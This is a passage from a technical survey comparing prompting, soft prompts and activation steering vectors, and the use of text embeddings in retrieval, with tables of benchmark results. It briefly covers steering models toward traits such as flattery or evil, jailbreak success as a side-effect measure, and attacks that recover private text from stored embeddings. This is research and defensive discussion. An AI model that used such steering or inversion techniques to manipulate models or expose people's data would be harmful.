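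Trained soft prompts may not use all their capacity. *All You Need is One* (2025) examined attention in T5-Base, a model with a separate encoder for its input, and found that the soft vectors attended mostly to one another and interacted little with the text. Petrov and colleagues similarly found that attention was divided among the prefix vectors in nearly the same way for every input, so a prefix of many vectors has much the same effect as a prefix of one.

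Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove limits on written prompts that depend on length in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. Short prompts can't control long answers, partly because there are fewer possible short prompts than long answers. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are 1,000 prompts of three tokens but 100,000 answers of five, so most answers have no prompt of their own. A short prompt also loses influence as the answer gets longer and attention has more text to cover. A prompt can also be so long that the query hardly matters, and two queries of the same length that end in the same token then get practically the same answer.

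Yu and colleagues recommend keeping the length of a prompt in proportion to the length of the answer, but the proofs only weakly support this advice. They show that some specially built transformers avoid both problems at proportional lengths. They also show that every model has some prompt length at which the query stops mattering, but that length could be far longer than any prompt in use.

They also show that a prompt that does well on a set of examples will reliably do as well on new ones only if the examples far outnumber the prompt's tokens. A page-long system prompt refined against a dozen test questions falls well short of this, although this is a worst-case bound.

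They also prove that finding the best written prompt is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer. A fast method for finding it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. Soft prompts are easier to search for because their entries can change by small amounts and the model's gradients indicate which way to change them.

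## Steering with vectors compared with prompting

Someone with access to a model's activations can skip the search for the right prompt and add a vector to the activations directly. In its simplest form, steering changes the activation *A* at every position in one layer:

steered A = A + α × z

The steering vector *z* stands for a trait, such as politeness, and the number α sets the strength. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists six published methods that use this rule and differ in how they find *z*.

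### Computing a steering vector

Researchers usually compute *z* as a difference of means. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes the procedure for a preference for quick rewards. The model reads a question that offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. One copy of the text ends with the letter for the immediate reward, the other with the letter for the later one. Braun saves the activation at that letter in both copies, repeats this for 250 questions and subtracts one average from the other:

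z = average with the trait − average without it

Here is the calculation for three questions and activations with two entries:

| Question | Immediate reward | Later reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (4, 2) | (1, 3) | (3, −1) |
| Average | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 0) |

The steering vector is (2, 0). With α = 1, it changes an activation of (1, 1) to (3, 1), which is well within the range of the examples. With α = 10, the result is (21, 1), which is far outside that range.

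Each layer works on a normalised copy of the residual stream, so adding a very large steering vector also shrinks everything else in that copy. When scaled to a length of 1, the original activation is (0.71, 0.71), the moderately steered one is (0.95, 0.32) and the heavily steered one is (1.00, 0.05). If the second entry held the subject of the user's question, later layers would hardly detect it after heavy steering.

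### AxBench

The first large comparison with prompting was *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It covers 500 concepts, which the researchers took from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder directions, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. For each concept, the steering methods could learn from 144 example responses, half of them with the concept. The steered model then answered ordinary instructions, and another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

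score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a model gains nothing by repeating the concept and ignoring the question. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and used the best one on the other half. For the prompting method, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers put that prompt before the instruction.

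Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects the concept in a text. These are the averages over both models:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the example responses more probable. The linear probe is among the best detectors but is the worst of these five methods at steering. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore be poor at changing it, which is consistent with Park and colleagues' distinction between measurement and intervention.

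Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the model with 2 billion parameters to 1.07 on the one with 9 billion, while ReFT-r1's did not improve. For every steering method, a larger α steadily lowered the score for following the instruction. In earlier layers, the concept score, which measures the intended effect, also fell once α passed a certain point.

The low ranking of sparse autoencoders is open to dispute. Wu and colleagues partly attribute it to shallow automatic descriptions, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues, based on tests with Stack Exchange forums, that autoencoders can beat simple baselines.

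### Broad traits and exact words

AxBench's concepts are often narrow, which may have put vectors at a disadvantage. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the same kinds of trait at three levels of detail. For example, the model should express autonomy at the broadest level, do so by describing choices as its own at the next, and use the word "self-authored" at the most specific. The 72 targets are split evenly among personality, sentiment and language features. The score is again the harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency ratings, but each rating now runs from 0 to 4.

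Averaging the results for Gemma 2 9B over the three areas gives these scores:

| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompting, no examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

RePS trains its vector on pairs of answers, one with the trait and one without. In their text, Xu and colleagues give somewhat lower averages for the vector methods, such as 2.76 for difference of means on broad traits, but there too vectors roughly match prompting on broad traits and fall far behind it on exact wording, where difference of means does about as badly as no steering. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar decline.

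Increasing the steering strength often didn't help the model produce exact wording, even when it ruined the rest of the answer. This is unsurprising, because when a prompt contains the word "self-authored", attention can copy it at the right moment. A vector has to raise the scores of several tokens in the right order, but it adds the same numbers at every position. Language models are also trained extensively to follow written instructions, but not to respond to added vectors.

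### Prompts push some tokens harder than others

Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a prompt's effect varies from token to token. They had a model write an answer under an instruction, for example to flatter the user. They then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction and subtracted the two activations at each token. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. (Cheng and Kriegeskorte's finding that one shift explains much of a prompt's effect is compatible with this, because they compared many texts at a single position.)

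Ordinary steering shifts the activations of all these tokens equally. In the layer where it was applied, this left them further from the activations produced by prompting than they were without steering, though later layers partly corrected the error.

Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

steered A = A + α × λ(A) × z

λ(A) = max(0, w · A + b)

Suppose *w* is (0, 1), *b* is −1 and *z* is again (2, 0). An activation of (1, 1) gets a λ of 0 and does not change. An activation of (1, 3) gets a λ of 2, so with α = 1 it moves to (5, 3). Training adjusts *w*, *b* and *z* until the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. The researchers kept only answers in which the prompt had worked, so the method could outperform the prompt it is trained to imitate.

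The tests covered three undesirable traits: evil, flattery and making things up. A language model rated how strongly the answers showed each trait, out of 100. The comparison used the steering strength at which steered answers were as coherent as prompted ones.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Imitation, equal strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
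| Imitation, varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Imitation, equal strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Imitation, varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The full method beats prompting on all three models, but only narrowly on the two Llama models. Varying the strength helps a lot when steering in one layer but makes little difference when steering in all layers, where equal strength works better on the smallest model. Most of the improvement over difference of means therefore comes from training the vectors to imitate prompts and from steering in every layer.

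The full method outscored prompting on AxBench, by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller Gemma model and by 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger one. On the smaller model, the method's answers expressed the concept more strongly but were noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

Results were mixed for instructions about format. Gemma 2 9B followed 71.9% of them with the best version of all-layer steering and 85.7% with prompting, while the two methods were close on three other models. Some of these instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single vector for "write in sections" can't convey. Combining the methods worked better than prompting alone. Adding single-layer steering to the prompt raised the share of instructions followed from 61.8% to 85.5% on Mistral 7B and from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma 2 9B, although Mistral's answers became less coherent.

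### Steering one token

A prompt acts through the context that precedes the answer, whereas steering usually continues while the model writes. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked whether steering could also stop early. They prove that, for a single attention head with the rest of the context fixed, changing one existing activation can usually have exactly the same effect as adding one token to the prompt. The match holds only for some of the later activations that attend to the changed one, and longer prompts are harder to match.

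Their method, prefix steering, starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after one or a few tokens. They tested it with difference-of-means vectors on four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were to refuse harmful requests, express positive sentiment, be polite, and give the final answer to a math problem in one of two formats.

Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, and the models did better on tests of general knowledge or mathematics than when they were steered throughout. In one example, the researchers changed only the activation at the end of a request for instructions to make a dangerous drug. The model began with "Sorry" and then refused without further steering. Brief steering also affected the format of the final answer after a long stretch of reasoning.

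Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the answer in a box. Steering was better at producing refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models tend to box mathematical answers, so a request for plain text works against a tendency that the vector can override.

Briefly adding a steering vector may affect later text because it leaves a lasting change in the activations that later tokens read, or because it changes the first few words, which then act as part of the prompt. After "Sorry", a refusal is the natural continuation even if the vector left no lasting change in the activations. The experiments don't separate these explanations. In two of the models in Li and colleagues' coin-toss experiments, new evidence soon removed most of the effect of a vector added once, so the effect of brief steering may not last when the rest of the conversation favors different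 behavior.

The comparison with continuous steering also has a weakness. Zhu and Zhu tried only four strengths for ordinary vectors, each ten times the last. Continuous steering might have done better at a strength in between.

### Damage to other abilities

AxBench's scores cover relevance and fluency but would not detect a loss of mathematical ability or an increase in unsafe answers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods, including prompting and retraining, on the same two Gemma 2 models. Eleven of their measures concern side effects: relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, successful jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests. For each measure, they compared the steered model with the unsteered one and expressed the loss as a share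 of the measure's range. Their composite score is the average of the eleven losses.

On the larger model, Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with a composite loss of 0.12. No vector method expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage overall. This makes the method's win on AxBench less convincing, because AxBench left much of the damage unmeasured. However, the composite weights every measure equally, and some vector methods did better than prompting on particular abilities. A builder who cares mainly about one of those abilities could reasonably prefer a vector method.

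Side effects also grew when the instructions were not in English. On the smaller model, a difference-of-means vector learned from English raised the concept score by 0.31 in English and by the same amount, on average, in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. But the vector reduced relevance by 0.27 points out of 2 in English and by 0.61 in the other languages. Prompting reduced it by 0.11 in English and by 0.20 in the others.

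Weak steering sometimes improved an unrelated ability, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors carry parts of other concepts. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, found something similar within a single attention head of Llama 2 7B, on yes-or-no reading questions. The unsteered model answered 70.52% correctly. Steering all 128 entries of the head's output raised this to 73.70%, and steering one well-chosen entry raised it to 74.53%. Steering four helpful entries together raised accuracy further, and adding two harmful ones lowered it. The single entry's lead over the whole vector is small, and that entry was the best of about 32 they tried, so some of the lead may be luck. The harmful entries are better evidence that some parts of a vector can reduce the benefit of steering with the rest.

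### Concepts and inputs that resist steering

A vector that works on average can still fail on many individual inputs. Braun describes a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which vectors moved a substantial share of answers the wrong way. This happened partly because the models favoured certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even though the training examples were balanced. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model were usually hard to steer in the other, so the problem seems to depend more on the concept and its examples than on the model.

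Braun's own tests covered 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. In the reward example, the three differences have an average cosine of 0.95 with the steering vector. Differences of (2, 5), (2, 0) and (2, −5) would produce the same vector, (2, 0), but their average cosine with it would be only 0.58, because two of the three point in very different directions from it.

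Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a slightly better predictor, which compares the length of the vector with the spread of the examples:

separation = |z|² / (variance with the trait + variance without it)

In the reward example, |z|² is 4 and the variances, summed over both entries, are 2 and 3, so the separation is 0.8. Across six models and 38 datasets, separation correlated at 0.76 with how quickly the model's preference for the desired answer grew with α. In artificial data, where the researchers knew the concept's true direction, separation closely tracked how well the difference of means recovered that direction. Vectors may therefore fail mainly because the examples give the wrong direction. This evidence is only correlational, though, and all the tests of real models used multiple-choice questions.

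In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tests a different predictor that needs no steering examples. He applies the logit lens at each layer and measures how often the correct answer ranks first. Across 24 two-way concepts, the best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Accuracy was about 0.70 for identifying which continent a place belongs to, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in Llama 8B. For concepts involving odd and even numbers, accuracy was below 0.05 and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

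Billa distinguishes three cases. If the logit lens finds the answer at a layer, steering with a difference of means should work there. If only a trained nonlinear network finds it, steering may need a more complex method, and if neither finds it, no method will work at that layer. The second claim is the least certain. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", the trained network found the answer at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, long before the logit lens did, but a network that strong may have computed "Thursday" rather than read it from Gemma's activations.

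The high correlations also come from concepts that Billa matched in format and number of answers. Among five more varied groups of questions, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. Part of the high correlations also arises because the logit lens and the measure of success both depend on the score of a single token. The method is most useful for choosing a layer. Many people steer in the middle of the model by default. On Billa's factual examples, steering there had no effect, but steering at later layers worked. Refusal, however, could be steered from the middle layer.

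### What a vector offers that a prompt does not

There is good evidence that steering can adjust a trait by degrees. A builder can write "be slightly more formal" in a prompt, but can set α, the steering strength, to any value. In most of these experiments, the trait grew stronger as α increased, up to a point. Bigelow and colleagues' equation predicts the average effect of a given α. Side effects usually grow too, which limits the usable range, and researchers have to find that range separately for each concept or method.

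A steering vector also takes up no room in the context, since it adds no tokens. None of these comparisons measured how much this saves in practice. The saving in computation may be modest when software already reuses a system prompt's stored keys and values.

Researchers have also used vectors to test hypotheses about what information a model uses. A prompt changes many activations, so its success doesn't reveal which change mattered. Adding one direction is a more specific test, as it was in Othello-GPT. The test still needs a control, because adding any large enough vector changes the output. For this, Yang and colleagues shuffled the same examples at random between the two groups and recomputed the vector.

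## Text embeddings in search and retrieval

Text embeddings are vectors that search systems use to compare whole passages, and they usually have a few hundred to a few thousand entries. A provider returns one for any passage a builder sends, so they are much easier to get than the activations needed to steer a model, which a builder must access while the model runs.

### From many activations to one vector

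Most embedding models are transformers without the final step that predicts a token. They compute an activation for each token, then pool these into a single vector for the passage. Mean pooling takes the average, so three tokens with activations (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 4) give (1, 2). Another method keeps only the last token's activation, which in a decoder-only model is the only one that can draw on the whole passage.

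Pooling alone doesn't ensure that related passages get similar vectors. For that, developers use contrastive training. They collect questions together with passages that answer them, and adjust the model's weights until each question lies closer to its own passage than to the others. The usual loss, InfoNCE, resembles the loss for next-token prediction, with passages in place of tokens:

loss = −log( e^(s × cos(q, d⁺)) / sum over all passages d of e^(s × cos(q, d)) )

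Here *q* is the vector of the question, *d*⁺ that of the correct passage, and *s* a fixed scale. Take the question "How do I open a savings account?", three passages and a scale of 20:

| Passage | Cosine before training | Softmax share | Cosine after training | Softmax share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an account (correct) | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.998 |
| Closing an account | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
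| Fishing from a river bank | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.1 | 0.000 |

The loss falls from 2.13 to 0.002. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the passage about closing an account, which shares most of its vocabulary with the correct one. Developers call such passages hard negatives and look for them. The passage about fishing contributes almost nothing to training because it never scored close to the correct one.

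*ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes a typical training recipe, with mean pooling, a scale of 20 and a million triplets, each containing a question, a correct passage and a hard negative. Each batch holds 1,024 triplets, and the passages for the other questions in the batch also count as wrong answers, so each correct passage is compared with more than a thousand wrong ones.

### Why a chat model's own activations do worse

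Pooling an open-weight chat model's activations without contrastive training usually produces poor embeddings. The clearest figures are for BERT on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which averages scores for tasks such as search, clustering and classification. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) lists an average of 38.33 for BERT without contrastive training, below the 41.97 for GloVe, whose word vectors ignore context. Two contrastively trained versions of BERT scored 45.45 and 48.72.

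Comparing passages by meaning requires a well-structured space, which the pre-training objective does not address, as *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) notes. The activations may contain the relevant information, but cosine similarity weights every entry equally, including those that have little to do with the topic. If the first entry is large for every text and the second carries the meaning, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 despite their opposite meanings. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists this crowding of vectors in similar directions, known as anisotropy, among the problems that limit what cosine similarity can express.

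The choice of layer also matters. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every MTEB task, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model. *ReverseEOL* (2026) also found the last layer consistently worse in three models with about 7 billion parameters, and suggests this is probably because that layer mainly serves next-token prediction. But in those tests the best layer was usually the second-to-last or close to it. The two studies used different models and tasks, and *ReverseEOL* also put the text inside a prompt designed to elicit an embedding, which may explain why later layers did better there.

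There is good evidence against using the last layer by default, but no fixed rule that the middle is best. The choice of layer matters less with contrastive training, which can adapt the final layers to comparing passages. Many current embedding models begin as ordinary language models. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026), for example, starts from a small Qwen3 model and learns both from contrastive losses and from the vectors of a larger embedding model.

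### One question through a retrieval system

The main use of text embeddings alongside chat models is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt. Suppose a shop has a staff handbook of 30,000 tokens, and a customer asks, "Can I return a lamp I bought in the sale?" With the settings that *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) used for its standard system, the process goes like this:

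1. The software splits the handbook into chunks of 300 tokens that overlap by 20%. Each chunk starts 240 tokens after the one before, which makes 125 chunks.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector with 1,024 entries, and the software stores the vectors next to the text.
3. When the question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too.
4. The software compares this vector with the 125 stored ones and picks the five closest chunks.
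5. It pastes the text of those chunks, up to 1,500 tokens, into the prompt with the customer's question.

The chat model receives the text of the five chunks, but not the vectors the software used to choose them. The software can now discard the question's vector. The chat model looks up its own token embeddings for the pasted text and computes its own activations, as it would if a person had copied the text in by hand. If the third chunk says that sale items are exchange-only, the model can answer correctly, but if the search missed that chunk, the model has no other access to its contents.

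Because the embedding model and the chat model are separate, they can come from different companies, and either can change without retraining the other. But a builder who changes the embedding model normally has to embed the whole collection again, since vectors from two models have unrelated coordinates. Nvidia's latest models avoid this by keeping the previous generation's text embeddings while adding support for document images, so existing text indexes still work (Oldridge, 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank*).

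Many systems also use a reranker, a model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and scores the pair. It is too slow for a whole collection but practical for the top hundred results. In Oldridge's experiments, reranking made search more accurate and reduced the number of tokens agents used.

### Sets of documents that no question can return

The stored vectors also limit which documents a search can return together. Suppose four documents have these vectors in a plane:

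north = (0, 1)

east = (1, 0)

south = (0, −1)

west = (−1, 0)

A question with the vector (*a*, *b*) gives east a score of *a* and west a score of −*a*, so at least one of them scores zero or less. North and south score *b* and −*b*, so at least one of them scores zero or more. East and west can therefore never be the clear top two, and by the same reasoning neither can north and south, which leaves only four of the six possible pairs.

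A third dimension solves the problem. If the four documents have the vectors (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), their scores for a question at (1, 0, 0) are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the search returns the first two. A question at (0, 1, 0) returns the first and third, and one at (0, 0, 1) returns the first and fourth. Reversing the signs of these question vectors returns the other three pairs.

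Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general limit. Let there be *n* documents, and require that for every set of *k* documents, some question scores all of them higher than the rest by at least 2γ, with all vectors of length 1. Then the number of dimensions *d* must satisfy:

number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

The proof works by counting how many question vectors fit into the space. Two question vectors that return different sets by the required margin must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them can't overlap. All these balls lie inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. Dividing the larger ball's volume by the volume of one small ball gives the formula.

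With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions to be able to return any pair of documents, at least 52 for any set of ten, and at least 3,296 for any set of a thousand. The real requirement can be higher. For pairs drawn from four documents, for example, the formula gives a minimum of only one dimension, but even two are too few.

To test how many documents vectors of a given dimension can handle, Weller and colleagues optimised document and question vectors directly, without using any text, to make every pair of documents retrievable. They added documents until the optimisation failed, which happened at 10 documents in 4 dimensions, 120 in 20 dimensions and 626 in 45 dimensions. A curve fitted to these results puts the limit for 1,024 dimensions at about 4 million documents, but this figure is little more than a guess because 1,024 is more than twenty times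 the largest dimension tested.

### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues then built a test called LIMIT. Its documents are 50,000 short profiles of people and the things they like, and its 1,000 questions have the form "Who likes quokkas?" Each question has exactly two correct profiles, drawn from a group of only 46, and the questions cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs in that group. A smaller version contains just the 46 profiles.

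The table shows the share of correct profiles that each method found. BM25 is a standard keyword formula that gives more weight to rarer words. ModernColBERT keeps a vector for every token, matches each token of the question with the most similar token in the document, and adds up the similarities of these pairs.

| Method | Among the top 100 of 50,000 (%) | Among the top 2 of 46 (%) |
|---|---|---|
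| Qwen3 Embedding | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Gemini Embedding | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Promptriever | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| ModernColBERT | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | 93.6 | 97.8 |

The questions are trivial to answer by reading the profiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 correctly when given them and the 46 profiles in one prompt. Keyword search, however, handles synonyms poorly. When the researchers replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 38.9%.

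### Too few dimensions or the wrong vectors

The embedding models probably did not fail for lack of dimensions. *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves that 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough to return any set of up to *k* documents by cosine, however many documents there are. In LIMIT, *k* is 2, so five dimensions are enough. Yet Weller's optimisation in five dimensions failed at 14 documents, so its failures are partly due to the optimisation method.

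The five-dimensional solution isn't usable in practice, because with many documents the margins become so small that rounding errors would destroy them. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, therefore ask how many dimensions give the largest margin possible. That number grows in proportion to *k* × log(*n*/*k*), where *n* is the number of documents and *k* is the number of correct answers. Multiplying the number of documents by a thousand adds only a fixed number of dimensions per correct answer, so a large collection is much less of a problem than a large set of correct answers.

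A rough calculation for LIMIT supports this. Suppose every item that people like has a random vector of length 1 with 1,024 entries, and a profile's vector is the rescaled sum of its 48 items' vectors. The cosine between an item and a profile is about 1/√48 = 0.14 if the profile contains the item, and typically about 0.03 in magnitude if it doesn't. The top 100 of 50,000 profiles would then include about 96% of the correct ones. The best embedding model in the table, which has four times as many dimensions, found 18.9%.

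The same calculation shows why large collections are still hard to search. Among 46 profiles, the strongest accidental match has a cosine of about 0.07, well below 0.14. Among 50,000, it reaches about 0.13, so an incorrect profile can easily rank above the correct one. Archish S and colleagues study this effect, known as drowning in documents. When they added web passages from a set of a million to a collection of scientific papers, the share of relevant papers in the top ten fell by roughly 20%. Keeping one vector per token helps because the word "quokkas" in the question can match "quokkas" in the profile directly, instead of an average over 48 items.

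Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, studied what limits embedding-based retrieval on 20 datasets. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to search for the best possible vector for each question. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents. Embedding models given only the question mostly retrieved less than 50%, even after further training on similar questions. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions require reasoning, the further-trained Qwen3 model retrieved 98% of the correct documents for its training questions and 25% for new ones.

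The 95% is weak evidence that the document vectors are arranged by meaning. A freely chosen vector with 768 or more entries can single out almost any handful of documents, much as the theory predicts, even if their arrangement has little to do with meaning. The result does rule out the document vectors' dimension as the main obstacle on these datasets, where the harder problem is computing the right vector from the question.

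Researchers disagree about whether training can fix this. Weller and colleagues trained a model on LIMIT-style questions about other items, and it placed at most 2.8% of the correct profiles in its top ten. Archish S and colleagues raised the figure from about 1% to 40% by training on a random part of the LIMIT data, but the model lost more than 40% of its score on ordinary web search. Models with one vector per token reached 98% and lost about 1% of their web search score.

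Some tasks may need several vectors per text, however well the model is trained. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs questions and documents for which a single vector per text would have to be exponentially large, while several vectors of manageable size are enough. For ordinary collections, a less demanding option is to combine embeddings with keyword search. Weller and colleagues recommend this, according to VentureBeat, because each method finds documents the other misses.

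### What the benchmarks measure

Scores on standard benchmarks have continued to rise. Jina's small model, with 677 million parameters, averages 71.7 on the current English version of MTEB. Oldridge reports that Nvidia's models had the best results on RTEB, a retrieval benchmark, as of 30 November 2026. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) points out that such rankings depend heavily on how one averages the scores, because benchmarks combine tasks with different kinds of scores.

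High average scores on standard benchmarks also don't predict performance on LIMIT. Of six embedding models that Weller and colleagues compared, Qwen3 had the best score on BEIR, an older retrieval benchmark, and the second worst on LIMIT. Schechter Vera and colleagues cut EmbeddingGemma 2's vectors to 256 entries with little loss on standard benchmarks, but on LIMIT, cutting Gemini's vectors from 3,072 entries to 256 reduced the share of correct profiles in the top 100 from 10.0% to 1.2%. A builder whose users ask for unusual combinations of documents should therefore test models on those users' questions rather than choose one from a leaderboard.

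### Recovering the text from the vector

Some companies have stored embeddings as a safer substitute for text, but an attacker can often recover text from its embedding. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) recounts that early methods recovered only an unordered collection of words. Vec2text, from 2023, recovers whole sentences. One model guesses the text from the vector, and a second repeatedly corrects the guess by comparing the guess's embedding with the original one.

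Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied this method to texts of 60 to 80 characters embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing. Exact matches probably understate the leak, since a reconstruction with one wrong word can still reveal a diagnosis. However, these results give little indication of how much an attacker could recover from a 300-token chunk, which is many times longer.

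*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reports that, besides the stolen vector, all the attacks it reviews require either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. Anyone can buy access to a commercial model. Adding noise to the stored vectors makes the text harder to recover but can also make search worse. *TextCrafter* (2025) tries to manage this tradeoff. The simplest policy is to protect embeddings as carefully as the text they came from, and to delete them when a user asks for the text to be deleted.

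### Agents that search with keywords

In 2025 and 2026, many developers gave their models ordinary file tools instead of a vector index. The best known is grep, a command that lists every line containing a given string. An agent (a model that calls tools in a loop) can search for one word, read a few lines around each match, and try another word if the first fails.

*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding search with file tools on BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require searching many times and combining weak clues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0% of the questions correctly with a search tool based on Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter embedding model, and 80.0% with file tools. The total cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. Most of the gain came from making better use of the relevant documents the agent found, rather than from finding more of them, because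 the agent could look inside them for an exact name or date and use that in its next search.

Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, asked 116 questions about long conversation histories, using five models in several harnesses (the software that runs the agent's loop). When search results went straight into the model's context, grep beat vector search in all ten combinations. These are some of the results:

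| Model and harness | Grep (%) | Vector search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Chronos | 86.2 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 93.1 | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 76.7 | 75.0 |

The last difference is two questions. The harness mattered about as much as the search method. With grep, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in Chronos, the researchers' own harness, and 76.7% in Claude Code. When the harness wrote the results to a file for the agent to open, vector search outscored grep in five of the ten combinations, and GPT-5.4's score with grep dropped from 93.1% to 55.2%. In Chronos, the agent also began with the top 15 results of a vector search, so even its grep scores depend partly on embeddings.

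Keyword search works better on some collections than others. *GrepSeek* (2026) trained an agent to search with keyword tools and got the best results on five of eight question-answering benchmarks, but found embeddings better suited to cases where the same thing goes by different names. An agent can try synonyms, but only those it thinks of. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) found that grep works noticeably worse on text converted from PDF files, where the conversion can corrupt the strings the agent searches for.

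Together, the studies make a good case for giving a capable agent file tools when the collection is small enough to scan and its wording is predictable, as in program code. They don't show that embeddings are obsolete. Li and colleagues themselves consider conventional indexes effective for large collections that rarely change, and a system that has to answer in one step can't refine its search as an agent does. Many products should offer both file tools and embedding search.

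### Whose representation the builder is using

A text embedding is a representation by Harding's criteria. It carries information about the passage, the search depends on that information, and it can be wrong, as when a question about opening an account lands closest to a passage about closing one. A builder who uses vector search is therefore working with the embedding model's representations, but usually wants to control the chat model. The builder can't use the shop's vector index to see or change what the chat model represents when it reads the returns policy.

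Even from the embedding model, the builder gets only a reduced form of the representations. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) describes the single vector as a narrow readout of a much richer set of activations, one for each token. Builders usually compute cosines and go back to the text, and they rarely look for directions in the vector or edit it. One exception is *ctELM* (2026), which uses language models to decode and manipulate embeddings of clinical trials. There, the language model takes the vector itself as input, whereas in ordinary retrieval the vector only determines which text the model gets.

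## Why builders work through text

A builder who uses text embeddings to find passages still gives the chat model only text. Ten years ago, the builder would have given a model the vectors themselves as input.

### From vectors to prompts

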